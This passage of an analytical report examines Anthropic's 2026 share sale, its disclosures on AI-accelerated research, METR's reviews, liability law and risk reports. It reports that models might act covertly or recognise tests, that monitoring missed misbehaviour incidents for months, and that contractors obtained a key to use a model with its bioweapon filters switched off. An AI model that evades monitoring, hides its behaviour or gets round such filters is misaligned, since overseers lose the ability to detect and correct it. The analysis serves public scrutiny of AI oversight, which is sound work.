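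In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, but noted that most of the relevant researchers, both at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. So Anthropic does not seem to have hidden a conclusion that it had crossed the threshold, but it gave the public the impression that the question was less close than its experts thought.

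This sort of gap is hard for outsiders to detect, and without METR's access, nobody outside the company could have asked about it. Securities law punishes half-truths, but it is unclear whether a court would consider "not yet by a factor of 2" to be one.

### How the estimates moved in the autumn

Anthropic published several more figures before the sale. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". Later that month, the company estimated in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate then rose to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, and to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models.

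These figures rise steadily, but they aren't directly comparable because they measure somewhat different things with different sets of models. "At least 1.5" is a minimum, and read as a series, 1.97 in July and 1.9 in October would suggest that nothing had changed.

METR's wider review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR saw internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers, but it did not use the models itself. AP (2026) reported the main finding on 5 November, which was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

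That finding is highly uncertain. METR's main analysis used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

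Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Among other things, METR could not discuss the forecasts for future models, which are presumably close to the evidence behind Anthropic's decision of 10 November.

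Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded publicly that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. According to Brinsa, he added that AI was accelerating the company's work, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". His opinion matters more than most because of his job, but he gave it three days after the first amendment, so it doesn't show what he thought when the company drafted the S-1.

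| Date in 2026 | Document | Pace of progress, or position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report, public version | Not yet doubled |
| 14 August | Risk report, private version | Just under two; more than two is "plausible" |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | "in line with current trends" |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | S-1 | "may not identify" an acceleration until afterwards |
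| 2 November | First amendment | Has failed to identify one in the past; "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review and assessment | About two by October; threshold plausibly crossed by July |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | That model has not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

According to this record, Anthropic published the August report about eleven weeks before it first warned investors that the threshold was near. Even the public version of that report gave readers more information about the pace of research than the October warning did, because it included an upper limit. The filing became more informative than the voluntary documents only on 10 November.

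### Why did the wording change?

Anthropic's lawyers had a strong reason to revise the passage in early November. METR, an outside evaluator, had ended its investigation on 29 October, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text before publication. Anthropic therefore probably knew by 2 November that METR was about to say the company's progress had roughly doubled. If Anthropic had kept the October wording, "may not identify", shareholders could later have cited METR's findings to argue that it had presented a known fact as a possibility.

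The words "may imminently meet" soon had the same weakness. METR said on 5 November that Anthropic might have met the threshold in July. The next day, Cotra used METR's public report to argue that the company had already met it. Anthropic had until 18 November to correct the passage without liability under Section 11.

Legal caution might also explain why Anthropic based its decision on future models. If it had said it had observed a doubling, investors could have asked when the doubling began, and whether the August report or the October S-1 had been misleading. A decision based on expectations gives them less reason to ask. It also follows the policy, and there is a good safety argument for it. Much of the evidence is "derived from lagging indicators", as Anthropic puts it, so a company that waits for benchmark results will learn about an acceleration after the research that caused it.

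But caution alone doesn't explain the second amendment. A nervous lawyer could have written that Anthropic "may already have met" the threshold, which would have been easier to defend and committed the company to less. Anthropic instead announced that it had made a decision. Most likely, opinion inside the company had been moving towards "yes" for months, and the approaching sale and METR's report forced it to settle on an answer. If so, the filing does reflect what insiders believed, but the date of the edit depended more on the legal calendar than on when anyone changed their mind.

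New evidence may have arrived between 2 and 10 November. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration", so it was evidently still working on the question that week. Outsiders can't tell whether it finished an analysis in those days or only finished debating one.

Anthropic filed an amendment on 2 November to add its third-quarter results, because the October S-1 contained results only to 30 June. Rijo reports that the amendment added revenue of $17.0 billion for the following three months and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme. The third-quarter results probably don't explain what Anthropic wrote about research in the amendment.

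None of those figures, including the bill for computing power, measures how fast models improve. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. This matters because a company can make faster progress by buying more chips, without any help from AI, and the policy does not count that progress towards the threshold. The accounts were an occasion for Anthropic to update its risk factors, as a 10-Q is for an established company.

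The role of SEC comments is harder to assess. The SEC's staff had been able to read Anthropic's draft since June, and an obvious question for them to ask about "may not identify" was whether the company had ever failed to identify an acceleration. Rijo reads the first amendment as an update of the accounts and not an answer to the staff, but an amendment can do both. The second amendment followed eight days later, when Anthropic had no new quarter to report. A letter from the SEC or METR's report may have prompted it.

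Investors may also have liked the news. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as depending on automating AI research, and the company had just reported an operating loss and about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing. A company in that position benefits if investors think its progress is speeding up. Anthropic went on to sell more shares than it had proposed on 17 November, at $83 each instead of $70 to $78, and the underwriters bought all the extra shares they were allowed to. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the total had reached 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion.

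There is no way to know how much of that demand came from one paragraph in the risk factors. Anthropic put the decision in a section that few people read, apparently without a press release, next to an admission that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration, which would be an odd way to advertise the threshold. The wish to impress investors might have made the company more comfortable with the disclosure, but it is a weak explanation for the edit.

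Meeting the threshold also brings burdens. Anthropic's policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from human and AI insiders. The company also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. These are plans, and although Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Still, a company that cared only about its share price would have had some reason to delay the decision until after the sale.

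In August, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic partly contradicted this prediction by declaring the threshold met even though the definition left room to argue otherwise. It then told investors that it was still working out what this implied.

### Documents that could settle the question

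| Document | When | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier drafts of the S-1 | On EDGAR since the public filing | Whether the October warning was already in the June draft |
| SEC comment letters and Anthropic's replies | 17 December 2026 at the earliest | Whether SEC staff asked about the passage |
| Next risk report | By about mid-February 2027, on the usual schedule | When and how Anthropic reached its decision |
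| First 10-K | By 31 March 2027 | Whether Anthropic repeats the decision after the sale |

The SEC's comment letters could give the clearest evidence of why Anthropic made these amendments. The 20-business-day waiting period for their release ends on 17 December, allowing for Thanksgiving. If a letter from late October or early November asked Anthropic whether it had ever missed an acceleration, or how close it was to its threshold, the amendments would look like responses to the SEC. That explanation would be very unlikely if the staff never raised the subject.

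Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. The next one should explain the decision of 10 November and, in particular, say when the company made it. The second amendment was very prompt if the company decided on 9 or 10 November, but if it decided in October, the phrase "may imminently meet" in the 2 November amendment understated what it already believed.

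On the cover of its third amendment, Anthropic ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer", a category that includes companies that haven't been public long enough to face shorter filing deadlines. It therefore has 90 days after its financial year ends to file its 10-K. It doesn't have to file a 10-Q first, because its prospectus already covers the third quarter. If Anthropic drops the decision from the 10-K without explanation, the pressure of the sale will look more important than it does now. A bolder forecast in the 10-K would be ambiguous, because the safe harbour can protect the 10-K but did not cover the prospectus.

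None of these documents is likely to include the forecasts that Anthropic redacted. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A subpoena could give legislators METR's full report and the internal evidence. A shareholder lawsuit could also obtain this material, but only if the share price fell and a judge let the case proceed, and that would take years.

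## Why might a truthful filing still understate a catastrophe?

Companies write risk factors for investors, who can lose only the money they put in. If an accident with an AI model did more damage than its developer could pay for, other people would bear the rest. A company could therefore accurately describe every risk its shareholders face and still give a catastrophe less prominence than the loss of a big customer.

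### A $30 trillion accident and a $100 billion contract

Consider an invented company worth $1.5 trillion. It faces a 1% chance of an accident that would wipe it out and cost the world $30 trillion, and a 20% chance of losing a contract worth $100 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected loss:

| Invented event | Chance | Loss to shareholders if it happens | Expected loss to shareholders | Expected loss to the world |
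|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $300 billion |
| Lost contract | 20% | $100 billion | $20 billion | Little, if a competitor wins the contract |

If the company ranked its risks by what they could cost shareholders, it would put the contract first. An accident ten times as bad would not change the order, because the share price cannot fall below zero.

By the same arithmetic, preventing the accident can be a bad investment for the company. Suppose it could remove the danger completely for $20 billion. The world would avoid an expected loss of $300 billion, but shareholders would pay $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $15 billion. Economists use the term "negative externality" for a cost, such as pollution, that a company imposes on outsiders without paying for it.

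Shareholders would suffer from the accident in other ways too, and some might die in it. But they would face that danger whether or not they owned the shares, so it gives them no reason to sell.

Human extinction is the extreme case. Nobody would be left to sue, and investors who had bet against the shares could not collect. Extinction would ruin the shareholders of a soft-drinks maker and an AI developer alike, so the risk hardly helps anyone choose between the two. It could affect how much people invest, since someone who took it seriously might save less and spend more. But a lawyer could argue that a reasonable investor, whose judgement decides what is material, would care more about a contract than about the risk of extinction.

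### Do diversified investors bear the other losses?

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so a disaster that one company causes can cost them money on the others. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion in shares, including $2 billion in an AI developer. If an accident destroyed the developer and took 10% off the value of every other company, the fund would lose its $2 billion stake and another $9.8 billion on its other shares. The fund would want to know about the second loss, but Item 105 only requires the developer to explain how a risk affects the developer itself or the securities it is selling.

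Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, used this reasoning to explain why big investors press oil companies to cut emissions. In a hypothetical example that Condon calls an oversimplification, the fund manager BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fall by 20%. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two companies, but a standard climate model suggests that the cuts would spare the rest of its portfolio $9.7 billion in damage over a century, so it comes out ahead.

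Index funds generally can't sell a company's shares because they dislike its risks, so they have little use for details about any one company. Yet they were among the most vocal in demanding that oil companies disclose climate risk. Condon suspects that they wanted to influence the companies. In 2017, shareholders made 18 proposals asking fossil fuel companies and utilities to analyse how limiting warming to two degrees would affect them, and the proposals won an average of 41% of the vote.

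Delaware's Court of Chancery considered whether companies must be managed with diversified investors in mind. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm its platforms did to the wider economy because most of its shareholders were diversified. Meta's board had opposed a proposal for a report on that subject in 2022. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and that regulation is a better tool than corporate law for addressing externalities. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but expresses concern that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may do voluntarily.

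Diversified investors' interests only partly match the public's. They lose money when companies lose value, so a pandemic that mostly killed people in poor countries might cost them little. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who warn that an investor with stakes in several competitors benefits if those companies all raise their prices. In AI, such an investor might benefit if the competitors stopped racing one another, which could be good for safety.

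Investors also have limited influence. Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta with 13.6% of its shares, according to Laster. At Anthropic, a company owned by the co-founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

### Making developers pay for harm to outsiders

If courts made developers pay for the full risk they impose on others, that risk would become a risk to shareholders, and companies would have to disclose it. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that American law can't do this yet, because most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

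*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the article, describes a second obstacle. Victims would usually have to prove that the developer was careless by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and under current law, declining to build the system doesn't count as one.

Weil therefore proposes strict liability, under which a developer would pay even if it had been careful. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. His most unusual idea is to charge developers for catastrophes in advance. After a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to make the developer pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

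For example, if the invented company caused the $30 trillion accident, it could pay at most $1.5 trillion, so it would bear only $15 billion of the $300 billion expected cost. Courts would have to collect the other $285 billion through punitive damages for smaller accidents. With a 50% chance of one such accident, those damages would need to be $570 billion, which the company could pay. With a 10% chance, they would need to be $2.85 trillion, nearly twice what the company is worth.

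The scheme depends on warning shots, which are smaller accidents that come before a catastrophe and have similar causes. Weil concedes in a discussion below the summary that the scheme would not work well if companies expected few warning shots. He also accepts that it could encourage a company to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore limit the damages to cases where the same precautions would reduce both risks.

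A filing can accurately report a modest legal risk from an enormous danger because developers don't currently face the kind of liability that Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Even people who take catastrophic risk seriously disagree about the role of lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied that liability addresses the underlying problem directly.

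### Does a public benefit corporation have to disclose more?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance profit against the public's interests, but this doesn't necessarily require it to tell the public about dangers they face.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires much less than that. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement of its public-benefit goals, how it measures progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of its success. It doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. According to Park (2025), in *Will Public Benefit Companies Commit Securities Fraud?*, companies have a lot of discretion over what these reports include, and there is no penalty for failing to file one.

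Outsiders can't enforce the balancing duty, because under the statute directors don't owe it to them. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, a threshold many funds would meet. But they would probably lose, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

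A Delaware court first applied this standard to directors' duties on 29 July 2026. It dismissed the claims, which concerned a financing deal that could raise some investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that directors have "significant protection and flexibility". They work at Wilson Sonsini, which also advised Anthropic on its S-1.

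*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) also finds significant limitations in the statute. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

Anthropic has an unusual safeguard in a trust that can elect a majority of its directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust could affect what the board is willing to sign, but it doesn't change what the SEC requires.

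A company's public mission may also affect its disclosures indirectly, by giving it more to say and so more chances to mislead. Park found that investors had brought securities class actions against three of 14 listed public benefit corporations. He also describes a case against The Honest Company, which has a social mission but a conventional legal form. It told investors that it was "dedicated to developing clean, sustainable, effective and thoughtfully designed products", and that its nappies helped it win customers. Shareholders sued because customers had complained about the nappies. The judge refused to dismiss the statements as puffery, although the court in the Google+ case had dismissed Google's praise of its own privacy programme on that ground.

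Item 105 should arguably also be read more broadly when a public benefit corporation sells shares. Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, and a catastrophe would defeat that purpose whatever it did to the share price. People who bought shares partly because of that purpose might consider the danger material. No court appears to have considered this argument, and a company that wanted to disclose less could answer that the SEC's rules are about investments.

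### Lawyers, length and missing numbers

Even a company that wanted to tell investors everything about a catastrophe would have to do so in a document written mostly under lawyers' influence. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 lists seven people at the law firm Wilson Sonsini and three at another firm, Freshfields, to receive copies. Lawyers' job is to protect their clients from lawsuits, so they tend to prefer wording that commits the company to little. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that Anthropic even warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". But the lawyers must have learned about models that conceal their behaviour from researchers, so they probably have more control over how Anthropic describes a danger than over which facts it starts from.

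Warnings also accumulate, because deleting one carries more legal risk than keeping it. Filings are therefore better evidence that a company has become more worried than that it has become less worried. If researchers solved a safety problem next year, the warning about it could stay in the 10-K for a decade. Readers can at least compare versions and look only at the new text.

Anthropic's risk factors make up about 30% of a 240,000-word filing, according to Chakravorti, and would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. Few investors will read them all, and Anthropic doesn't have to rank the risks for them. Length is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because software can search the text in seconds. Reporters found the sentence about existential risk on the day Anthropic published it, but they knew what to look for, and an unfamiliar danger on the sixtieth page would be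 easier to miss.

The missing probabilities are a more serious problem. The invented company could write that an accident "could" destroy it and that it "could" lose a contract, and investors would have no way to tell that one was 20 times as likely as the other. A range of probabilities would be informative, even though companies can reasonably object that nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe and that a precise figure would look more scientific than it is. Investors are used to uncertain estimates, such as oil companies' reports of how much oil they expect to recover. If those companies use probabilities to estimate their "proved" reserves, SEC rules require at least a 90% chance of recovering that amount.

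Developers also keep some of the best evidence secret. Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic (2023) told the US government that companies should have to disclose how they test their models, but not publicly if this would reveal intellectual property or confidential information. Some secrecy protects the public, since a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon might help someone make it. But companies can often publish the conclusion without the details. Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, but did not explain how its models had sped up the work.

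Finally, a company has no single belief to report. Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon both resigned from Anthropic with warnings in 2026. Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, left first, in February, with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI. Other researchers stayed, and some of them presumably disagreed with Sharma. An S-1 gives the position that the directors and executives were willing to sign, and investors have good reason to want it, because those people decide what the company does. To show the disagreement as well, a developer could publish each senior researcher's estimate of catastrophic risk without a name, as the Federal Reserve does with its policymakers' interest rate forecasts.

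### A prospectus for the public

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, suggested in Fortune on 30 October 2026 that Anthropic should publish a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to its prospectus. He argued that a prospectus covers the risks AI poses to shareholders, while the new statement would cover the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He based the proposal on Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation, and added that some of the risks to the public could eventually affect shareholders too.

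To find what the S-1 left out, he compared it with a register of AI risks he had assembled with the charity Oxfam. The register has 103 entries, drawn from investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports, and lists who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying too much on AI, and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label disturbing content. He says Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once in the S-1 and never mentions the loss of skills. In a Public Risk Statement, the company would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

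In *Not Everything Is About Investors*, the law professor Ann Lipton recounts how reformers in the early twentieth century and again in the 1970s wanted companies to report to the public. Both times, lawmakers and regulators settled for reports to investors, whom they expected to stand in for society. In *Corporate Reporting*, Lipton (2022) argues that this has distorted disclosure, because anyone who wants information about social harm has to present it as information about profits. She would require all large companies to report on their social performance, as the European Union has been doing, whether or not they sell shares to the public.

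Her version would cover OpenAI, which has no public risk factors. But she would define a large company by its assets, employees and revenue, which could leave out a small laboratory that has few staff and no sales but could still train a dangerous model. For catastrophic risk, a rule based on models' capabilities would make more sense.

A bigger weakness of Chakravorti's proposal, where catastrophes are concerned, is that his register lists harms people have already suffered, and these tend to be the kind that journalists and courts can document. A statement based on it would probably cover deskilled doctors more than engineered pandemics, just as the older companies' 10-Ks cover harmful chatbots more than weapons. It would also hold Anthropic responsible for many harms it didn't cause, such as the Dutch scandal, which began before the company existed.

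Anthropic could also object that it already publishes something similar. In its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses its progress towards five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and promises the public an "honest accounting" every year. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to publish test results, safety frameworks, system cards and a risk report at least every six months. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page describes a separate framework for complying with California's frontier AI law. Another document could easily repeat all of these.

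Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's public benefit disclosures describe its efforts more than its results. The foreword to the report does include results, such as the more than 33,000 serious software flaws that Claude helped find, but they are all benefits. A company that chooses its own goals and measures will find it easier to count the flaws its model found than to estimate the harm its model might do.

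Liability is the hardest part of a Public Risk Statement to design. If nobody could sue over the statement, it would be another voluntary document, but if anyone could, Anthropic's lawyers would have the same reasons to write it vaguely as they had with the S-1, and many more possible plaintiffs. A narrower approach would let a regulator or an outside evaluator such as METR check the statement against the company's private evidence and penalise false claims. The hypothetical company would then have to report the $30 trillion and its best estimate of the probability to someone who could ask how it arrived at both.

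## Do safety frameworks, risk reports and press statements say more?

Safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards contain far more about catastrophic risk than any developer's risk factors do. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated several dangers, described serious mistakes in its own safeguards, and explained why its ratings might be wrong. But developers can loosen frameworks that become inconvenient, and some have. A rating can also be sincere but mistaken, and Anthropic has already corrected one it published in February. Calling these documents "voluntary" is also misleading, because California law has banned misleading statements about catastrophic risk since January 2026, wherever a developer makes them.

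### Thresholds, tests and ratings

Safety frameworks define in advance what would count as dangerous, which the 10-Ks of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon do not. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

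Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that might resist human control. DeepMind's testers try to flag a model before it reaches one of these levels. In August 2025, Google reported in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had reached the early-warning stage for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Six months later, Alphabet filed a 10-K whose AI risk factor covered harmful content and defamation but did not mention weapons.

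Anthropic calls its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "voluntary" in the version that took effect in February. Under the policy, the company publishes its risk reports online, with some details redacted, such as how it trains models, and aims to have independent outsiders review them. The reports go further than system cards because they cover all of the company's models together, including unreleased ones, and end in a rating such as "low".

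Outsiders have also begun to compare developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside a company could escape its control. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Nobody checks risk factors this way. SEC staff read them and underwriters ask about them, but neither normally has access to training records or the expertise to interpret them.

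### From "very low" to "low"

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report covers four kinds of threat, and two of the ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low". One of the two, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings, went from "very low" to "low". Roughly, Anthropic calls a model misaligned when its processing includes something, other than an honest mistake, that could affect its behavior and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

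To reach a rating, Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each part, it considers the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that could do $1 trillion of damage, and safeguards would prevent 90% of that damage. Multiplying 2% by $1 trillion and by the 10% not prevented gives an expected damage of $2 billion, which would rise to $10 billion if safeguards prevented only half.

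Mowshowitz points out that this formula is true by definition and helps only if somebody can measure its inputs. He finds the argument about context-dependent misalignment especially thin because it rests mostly on the company's experience with earlier models. Much of the rest depends on the claim that the models would struggle to plan something harmful without leaving signs of it in their written reasoning or actions. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also lists as limitations that the models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and may realise more often than it thinks that they are being tested.

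The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". So the company published a higher rating than its method produced because it trusted the method less. That is sensible, but it means the rating depends partly on a judgement that outsiders can't reconstruct. The two ratings also may not measure exactly the same thing, because the reports name the category differently. In February Anthropic called it "Sabotage".

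The incidents gave Anthropic good reason to doubt its monitoring. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, noted that by Anthropic's own account the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In August it discovered an incident from January, which had gone undetected for even longer. Mowshowitz cites this delay in criticising the risk report, which relies partly on the idea that Anthropic's monitoring would detect serious misbehaviour by its models.

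Anthropic also published a review of the misalignment section by a version of its own model Claude Mythos 5 that had access to internal documents, code and Slack channels. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful, but said that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents. It also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

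A developer's own product is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, and Anthropic chose to publish the result. But Anthropic also told the public that senior staff disagreed with its official position. Risk factors leave out this kind of disagreement, and securities law allows a company to report its official position without saying how many of its senior staff disagreed.

The October prospectus describes the incidents that prompted the change. It also warns that the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline", which partly overlaps with the risk report's list of limitations. None of the passages that reporters and commentators have quoted from the prospectus mentions the rating or the fact that Anthropic had raised it ten weeks earlier. Investors who relied on those passages would know what the models had done and that tests might become less reliable, but not how dangerous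 Anthropic officially considered its models to be.

This omission may make the prospectus less reassuring, because the word "low" would comfort many investors. But specifically claiming that a danger is small exposes a company to more legal risk than a warning does, so a careful lawyer might prefer to keep the word in the risk report and out of the prospectus.

### METR's verdict in October

On 20 October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods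 would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees" suggests. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reassurance will stop applying as they improve. METR also read a version of the report with examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these gave METR the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

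Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review appear. Still, when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows, and this one case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a more critical review.

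METR had been more comfortable earlier in the year, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (the version dated 11 February) and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Even then, it thought several supporting claims were weak, and it noted minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

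Outside review can also improve the documents. METR criticised the automated-research section of the February risk report, then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines described in an updated review. The SEC's comment letters have a similar effect on a prospectus, although its staff ask whether investors have enough information, while METR asks whether the conclusion is right.

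Giving outside reviewers more access doesn't always mean more openness to readers. METR saw far more for its November work on the pace of research than it had for the October review, and it kept control of its conclusions. But Brinsa quotes METR as warning that Anthropic's redactions made readers rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, according to The Next Web, but had not requested one for the August report.

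### Eleven months without biological filters

The other worsened rating concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic runs filters, called classifiers, that are supposed to block a model's answer when somebody seeks help with such a weapon. It introduced them with a new generation of models in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers for training. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the record-keeping, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

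About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the lower tier of attacker it worries about, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models at one of these vendors.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 others came from tests of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

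Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is plausible, but the random sample came only from transcripts that Sonnet 5 had already flagged, so it gives no indication of how many dangerous ones the model missed. The company's most useful admission was that the discovery "leads us to believe" that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

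A second failure happened on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Anthropic's February report rated this kind of biological risk "very low" while the filters were off. In August, the company wrote that it had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, and changed the February rating to "low". Nothing suggests that the February rating was dishonest. The people who wrote it did not know about the fault, and a threat of prosecution would not have changed that. Legal liability gives companies a reason to look harder, especially under Section 11,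 whose due-diligence defence can protect directors who investigate, but it works poorly against a danger that nobody at the company has thought to look for.

None of the passages quoted from the October prospectus mentions the eleven-month gap. The closest is the admission that safeguards against misuse are "incomplete" and that people have bypassed them before. A contractor on these platforms didn't need to bypass the filters, because Anthropic itself had turned them off. Facebook's general admission about hackers had a similar shortcoming.

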